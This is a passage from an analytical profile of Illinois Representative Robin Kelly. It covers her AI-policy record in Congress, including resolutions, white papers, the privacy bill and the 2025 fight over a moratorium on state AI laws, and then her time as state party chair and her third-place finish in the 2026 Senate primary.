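It is hard to credit the resolution with any of this. The House approved the final defense bill by 335 to 78 on the same day that it adopted H. Res. 1250, according to CSET's *Legislative Roundup* (2020), so the bill's AI provisions already existed. The House version had contained several AI amendments by July, when the first of the four papers appeared. Congress enacted the bill over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. Congress must still provide any authorized money in a separate law.

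The open-data law also originated independently of Hurd and Kelly's work on AI. In their 2018 white paper, they urged the Senate to pass it, but the House had already passed it unanimously the year before. Their hearings may have made colleagues more receptive to AI legislation in general, though that would be a modest influence.

In the related field of cybersecurity, Kelly sponsored the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act with Hurd's support. It became law on December 4, 2020, the day H. Res. 1250 was introduced. The act covers internet-connected devices, such as cameras and sensors, that federal agencies own or control. NIST must set minimum security standards for them, and agencies generally may not buy or use a device that would prevent them from meeting those standards. Agencies can waive the ban in some cases, including for national security. The law does not directly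 regulate devices sold to the public, but it gives manufacturers that want federal contracts a reason to improve their products.

That law gave agencies duties and restricted what they could buy, which the AI resolution could not do. It also dealt with one well-defined problem, while the resolution covered subjects from school curricula to weapons. National Journal had warned in July 2020 that Hurd's retirement might make it harder to get the AI recommendations through Congress. None of the laws Kelly has sponsored deals specifically with AI.

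### Trust, bias and privacy

At an industry event on November 16, 2022, Kelly argued that AI could do real harm if people did not trust it or if organizations deployed it recklessly, and that this harm would also hold back the technology. She was most concerned about bias. "People who look like me are most likely to be negatively impacted," she said, according to MeriTalk.

Her first step was to settle on common terms. Experts at congressional hearings had used different terms for transparency and ethics in AI, she said, and companies that wanted to behave well did not know what the government expected. She thought NIST's work on its framework had helped. She also said Congress was "playing catch up" on digital laws, and cited the European Union's data protection law as one the United States still had to match.

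The bill was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Energy and Commerce had approved by 53 to 2 that summer. It would have set national rules for the personal information companies collect and required some of them to assess whether their algorithms could cause harm, including discrimination. Kelly called these "concrete steps to put guardrails around AI's potential harms." She went further than the 2018 white paper by supporting binding requirements, but she kept its concern about overregulation and wanted rules that were not "overly burdensome for companies."

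### The ban on state AI laws

In 2020, Kelly predicted that AI would not become very partisan because both parties wanted the United States to lead. In May 2025, her own committee, Energy and Commerce, split along party lines over a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Republicans on the committee had added to a large budget bill. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that Democrats tried to remove the ban and failed.

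Kelly almost certainly voted in committee against the bill that included a federal ban on state AI regulation. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) gave the committee vote as 30 to 24, and IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* gave it as 29 to 24. Both counts have 24 votes against, and the committee had 24 Democrats. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22, with no Democrat in favor. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 to 1.

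These votes are limited evidence of what Kelly thought about the ban, because the budget bill also cut Medicaid, which was enough by itself to make her oppose it. On May 21 the subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade held a hearing on AI regulation, at which Jan Schakowsky, another Illinois Democrat, called the ten-year ban "insane." The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026) lists all of the subcommittee's ten regular Democratic members as present except Kelly. Her colleagues made the case against the ban that day, but one absence reveals little about her own position.

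Opposing the ban would be consistent with her earlier support for national rules. The 2022 privacy bill would also have overridden many state laws, but it would have replaced them with federal protections. The 2025 proposal restricted the states without creating comparable federal rules for AI.

### Her answers in 2026

In February 2026, during her Senate campaign, Capitol News Illinois asked Kelly what role, if any, the government should have in regulating AI. She said she wanted American workers to be ready to use AI "as a positive tool." She also wanted the country to keep its lead in the technology without sacrificing civil liberties or building "real world discrimination" into AI systems. She gave WTTW, Chicago's public television station, almost the same answer.

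These are goals rather than proposals for regulation. Kelly did not name a bill she would support, a practice she would ban or an agency she would put in charge. She also did not say whether states should be free to write their own AI laws, the question that had divided her committee nine months earlier.

She told both outlets that she had spent over a year working across party lines "to publish five white papers on AI." The project with the think tank produced four, a number the center repeats in *BPC Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023). The fifth is most likely *Rise of the Machines*, which came out a year before that project began. If so, her total is right, but it includes one paper issued in her own name and four that the center and its partners wrote in consultation with her.

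Kelly's answers leave out several risks. She talked about preparing workers but not about what should happen to people whose jobs disappear. She did not mention cyberattacks or faked videos, which she and Hurd had covered in 2018, or the military uses of AI, the subject of one of the 2020 papers. She also said nothing about chatbots that harm children or people losing control of highly capable systems.

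## Why did her bids for wider power in Illinois fall short?

After losing the treasurer's race in 2010, Kelly sought statewide influence three more times. She won the chair of the Illinois Democratic Party in 2021, lost it in 2022, and finished third in the 2026 Senate primary. Governor JB Pritzker, a billionaire Democrat, backed another candidate each time.

### Sixteen months as party chair

Michael Madigan chaired the state party from 1998 until February 2021, when he resigned amid a federal corruption investigation. He was also speaker of the Illinois House for most of that time, and he used the party mainly to raise money for House Democrats, who then re-elected him speaker.

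The party's central committee chose his successor. Voters in each congressional district, of which Illinois then had 18, elect one man and one woman to the committee. Each member's vote is weighted by the number of Democratic ballots cast in their district at the last primary. On March 3, 2021, Kelly won with 52% of the weighted vote, according to WTTW News' *Kelly Wins Fierce Contest to Lead the Illinois Democratic Party in Upset* (2021). She was the first woman and the first Black person elected to the post.

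Her opponent was Michelle Harris, a Chicago alderwoman with the support of Pritzker, Senator Tammy Duckworth and Madigan. Dick Durbin, the state's senior senator, backed Kelly, as did US Representative Jesús "Chuy" García and state Senator Cristina Castro, who had dropped out of the contest. Kelly's margin was so small that she probably could not have won without them.

Her opponents objected mainly on legal grounds. A 2002 federal law bars members of Congress, and any organization they control, from raising or spending money on state elections outside the federal limits. Kelly's lawyers told the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the state party had two accounts (Borden and Brown (2021), in *Request for an Advisory Opinion Regarding Service of Congresswoman Robin Kelly*). The federal account could take at most $10,000 a year from one person and nothing from corporations or unions. The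 state account could take larger gifts, as well as corporate and union money. If the FEC decided that Kelly controlled the state account, the federal limits would apply there too.

The Illinois Democratic Party raised most of its money under the looser state rules, according to Capitol Fax's *Outside counsel tells DPI that US Rep. Robin Kelly ineligible* (2021). The party's outside lawyers advised against giving Kelly even a restricted role unless the FEC approved it first. Kelly's side called the suggestion that she was ineligible "false and offensive." Former state Senate president John Cullerton proposed that Harris raise the state money while Kelly served as the party's public leader, but Kelly refused. According to Nowicki's *U.S. Rep. Kelly wins tight race for Democratic Party chair* (2021), Castro argued that the party should in any case stop serving one chamber of the legislature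 and raise money for Democrats across the state.

In July 2021 the FEC voted 5 to 1 to approve a workaround. A special committee, with no members appointed by Kelly, would run the state account. She could not review its decisions or punish staff for their work on it, and her name could not appear on the letterhead of its fundraising appeals, according to the FEC's *AO 2021-06* (2021). The party could therefore raise as much as state law allowed, but its chair could not ask for the largest donations.

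### How Hernandez replaced her

Kelly had been elected only to finish Madigan's term as chair. Every seat on the central committee was up for election in the June 2022 primary, and Pritzker gave at least $350,000 to candidates for party posts, according to a Chicago Sun-Times report reproduced in Rich Miller's *DPI coverage roundup* (2022). Pritzker's chief of staff and his campaign manager recruited state Representative Elizabeth "Lisa" Hernandez to run for chair, and the new speaker of the Illinois House supported her.

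On the morning of July 29, García, Castro and state Representative Delia Ramirez endorsed Hernandez. Their combined share of the vote left Kelly unable to win a majority, according to WTTW News' *Backed by Pritzker, Hernandez Wins Bruising Contest*. Kelly withdrew that afternoon, and the committee elected Hernandez unanimously the next day.

Pritzker said the dispute was about the law and not about Kelly, whom he called "a terrific leader" (Capitol Fax's *State central committee updates* (2022)). He said the FEC arrangement was not working and proposed that Kelly stay on as "federal chair," but she declined. She said the party had modernized its operations and the separate committee was working well. In her farewell speech, Dahl (2022) reported, she said she was disappointed to stop "when I had such little time to do the work." Will Davis, a Black state representative who supported her, said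 the governor "has to control the party."

Both explanations have some merit. *Democratic Party chair bows out in re-election bid* (Nowicki, 2022) reports that the party's two accounts raised a little over $2 million during Kelly's tenure, not counting Pritzker's own money. Cullerton said that was nowhere near enough. Kelly's supporters answered that 80% of the donors were new. Madigan is a hard standard to judge her by, because he raised money while he controlled the House as speaker, and any successor without that power would have struggled to match him.

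Pritzker had also opposed Kelly in 2021, before she had any fundraising record as chair. He may have been sincere about the legal doubts, which were already public, but disappointing fundraising cannot have been his original reason. He was the party's largest donor, and a chair of his choosing gave him more say over its money and candidates. The fundraising limits gave his side a good argument, but Kelly lost the chair because votes on the committee changed, partly through new members Pritzker had helped elect and partly because García and Castro switched sides.

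### The race for Durbin's seat

Durbin announced on April 23, 2025, that he would retire. Juliana Stratton, Pritzker's lieutenant governor, entered the race the next day. Pritzker endorsed her on April 25, and Duckworth soon did the same.

A week later the Chicago station NBC 5 reported that Pritzker's team was trying to keep other Democrats out of the race. Unnamed sources told the station that the team had called one possible candidate "damaged goods" in conversations with donors. The remark was about US Representative Lauren Underwood, who decided not to run, though some later accounts connect the episode with Kelly. Pritzker had already dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that he was telling candidates to wait their turn, and said he "would not dissuade somebody from running." In *What the heck?*, Rich Miller (2025) thought the alleged insult made no sense, but added that Pritzker's people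 "do have super-sharp elbows." The report is some evidence of pressure on Underwood, but very little evidence of pressure on Kelly.

Kelly announced her Senate campaign on May 6 with $2 million in her account (Szalinski, 2025, *U.S. Rep. Robin Kelly joins Democratic primary to fill Durbin's Senate seat*). In her launch video, she recalled refusing to stand for a moment of silence in the House after a mass shooting and said other members joined her the next time. US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, from Chicago's northwest suburbs, entered the race a day later. Like Kelly, he had worked for Alexi Giannoulias in the treasurer's office, where he was deputy treasurer. He lost the Democratic primary for comptroller in 2010.

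Kelly's "People Over Profits" platform did little to set her apart, since the candidates mostly agreed on policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super PACs Swarm Illinois Democratic Primary* (2026). The slogan also fit poorly with her fundraising, since she and Krishnamoorthi accepted money from corporate political committees, while Stratton pledged not to. Krishnamoorthi's campaign replied that Stratton had taken nearly $250,000 from corporations anyway.

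### Money, endorsements and polls

| | Kelly | Krishnamoorthi | Stratton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign raised, to March 31, 2026 | $3.5 million | $31.4 million | $4.8 million |
| Campaign spent, to March 31, 2026 | $3.3 million | $28.2 million | $4.1 million |
| Prominent supporters | Congressional Black Caucus PAC; Senators Cory Booker and Chris Murphy; the Brady Campaign | Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo; a Teamsters council | Pritzker; Senators Duckworth and Elizabeth Warren; EMILY's List |

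Krishnamoorthi raised more than any other Senate candidate in the country except Jon Ossoff of Georgia, the Daily Herald reported. Stratton's own campaign did not have much more money than Kelly's, but a super PAC called Illinois Future PAC paid for most of the television advertising supporting Stratton. The PAC had spent $11.3 million by early March, according to Capitol Fax's *Pritzker, Stratton address CBC complaints* (2026). Pritzker had given it $5 million in December.

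More than 50 members of the US House backed Kelly, most of them from other states, but she had lost old allies in Illinois. Danny Davis, Bobby Rush and Jan Schakowsky, who endorsed her in the 2013 special election, all supported Stratton in 2026, as did García. Durbin, who had backed Kelly in both contests for party chair, stayed neutral. Her campaign also suffered an early embarrassment when Representative Jonathan Jackson of Chicago, whom it had listed among 18 endorsers from the Congressional Black Caucus, said he was neutral, according to a Chicago Tribune report relayed by Miller (2025) in *Jackson says he didn't formally endorse Robin Kelly*.

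The Congressional Black Caucus complained about Pritzker's involvement in the Senate race two weeks before the primary. Its chair, Yvette Clarke of New York, said that a sitting governor "shouldn't be heavy-handing the race." Pritzker answered, "I just want the best person," and pointed out that Stratton was a Black woman too (Szalinski 2026, *Congressional Black Caucus accuses Pritzker of 'heavy-handing' Senate race*).

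Public Policy Polling, a Democratic firm, surveyed the race repeatedly, so its figures are useful for tracking changes over time. The table also includes a January poll by Emerson College and the last poll before the vote, by Victory Research.

| Date | Poll or count | Kelly | Krishnamoorthi | Stratton | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 25–26, 2025 | Public Policy Polling | 8% | 33% | 18% | 41% |
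| January 3–5, 2026 | Emerson College | 8% | 31% | 10% | 46% |
| February 2–3 | Public Policy Polling | 8% | 34% | 23% | 37% |
| February 23–24 | Public Policy Polling | 13% | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| March 9–10 | Public Policy Polling | 13% | 30% | 32% | 25% |
| March 13–15 | Victory Research | 14% | 32% | 29% | 25% |
| March 17 | Primary result | 18.3% | 32.7% | 40.4% | |

One poll, by Victory Research in November 2025, put Kelly second with 22%, four points ahead of Stratton, but the same firm had her at 11% in January.

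Late in the race, supporters of Kelly's rival Krishnamoorthi paid for advertising that promoted her, hoping to draw votes away from Stratton, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *As Senate race tightens, Kelly benefits from super PAC war* (2026). Kelly's own last television ad showed her knocking over a TV that was playing her rivals' attacks on each other.

### Why she finished third

Stratton won 507,689 votes, Krishnamoorthi 411,150 and Kelly 229,788. Seven minor candidates shared the rest.

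Kelly pointed to money, saying in NBC 5 Chicago's *Robin Kelly lays out her case in 2026 Illinois Senate primary*, "Well, money counts, unfortunately." Her campaign spent about an eighth as much as Krishnamoorthi's, in a state where candidates usually rely on television to reach voters outside their own districts. Yet Krishnamoorthi had about a third of the vote in both September and March, after spending $28 million, or roughly $69 per vote. Kelly spent about $14 per vote. A shortage of money can explain why she stayed unfamiliar to many voters, but the race did not simply go to the biggest spender.

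The governor's support for Stratton fits the polls better. In Emerson's January survey, Stratton led Kelly by only two points, well within the margin of error. Over the next ten weeks, Stratton rose sharply while Kelly gained much less. Stratton's campaign had raised only about $1.3 million more than Kelly's, so the largest difference between them was the super PAC supporting Stratton. Including its spending, Stratton's side had nearly five times as much money as Kelly's campaign.

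The effect of the money can't be separated from the effect of Pritzker's name, because the group's ads used both. One ad, "Endorse," was built around the governor's praise for Stratton, according to Capitol Fax's *Catching up with the federal candidates* (2026). The four broadcast debates in January and February may also have helped Stratton. Once she was clearly ahead of Kelly, she could tell voters that only she could beat Krishnamoorthi, as her spokesperson did in early March.

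A divided Black vote is a weaker explanation for Kelly's defeat. Kelly and Stratton, both Black women, competed for many of the same voters, but the division hurt Stratton too, and she won. In late February, Public Policy Polling also asked respondents to choose between Stratton and Krishnamoorthi alone. Without Kelly, Stratton gained ten points and Krishnamoorthi three, which turned her two-point deficit into a five-point lead. Kelly's candidacy was therefore a bigger threat to Stratton than to Krishnamoorthi, and his supporters evidently understood this.

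Kelly might have won if Stratton had not run. Based on the final results, she would have needed just over two-thirds of Stratton's voters to pass Krishnamoorthi, and the February poll suggests that many voters saw the two women as alternatives to each other. But Pritzker's advertising won over some voters for Stratton, and they might not have turned out for Kelly without it.

The county results give some support to the name-recognition argument. Kelly carried only Kankakee of the state's 102 counties, with 38.2% of the vote. Most of Kankakee's residents live in her 2nd district, and she had lost the county by nine points in her first general election for Congress. Stratton, who had twice won statewide on Pritzker's ticket, carried Cook and Will counties, where Kelly's district has many voters. Because the district covers only part of each county, the county totals do not show how Kelly did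 among her own constituents there.

The evidence suggests that Stratton overtook the field mainly because of the governor's intervention, and that Kelly could not respond mainly because she lacked money. In 2013 a billionaire's super PAC had advertised for Kelly and her strongest Black rivals had left the race, but in 2026 a billionaire supported a rival who stayed in.

### Who won the two seats

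Stratton beat the Republican nominee, Don Tracy, by 62.1% to 36.3% on November 3, 2026, and will take Durbin's seat in January.

Kelly could not run for the Senate and the House at the same time, so she gave up the House seat she had won with about 68% of the vote in 2024. Jesse Jackson Jr., whose resignation had given her the opening in 2013, tried to win it back. His opponents in the Democratic primary included state Senator Robert Peters and Cook County commissioner Donna Miller. Miller had defended Kelly during the 2022 fight over the party chair, saying she was "disturbed" that the abortion-rights group Personal PAC had sided with Hernandez (The Southland Journal's *'Dog Whistle' Sounded Against Congresswoman Kelly*).

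Outside groups spent heavily in this race too. Think Big, a super PAC in the political network Leading the Future, reportedly spent at least $1 million to support Jackson. The network's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants national rules on AI in place of separate state laws, the issue that divided Kelly's committee in 2025. Peters, who said he took no corporate money and relied on gifts of $15 to $20, complained super PACs had targeted him "because these people were scared of me" (WILL's *Why did super PACs spend millions lying to Illinois voters?*).

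Donna Miller beat Jackson in the primary and won the general election in November. She will succeed Kelly in January 2027.
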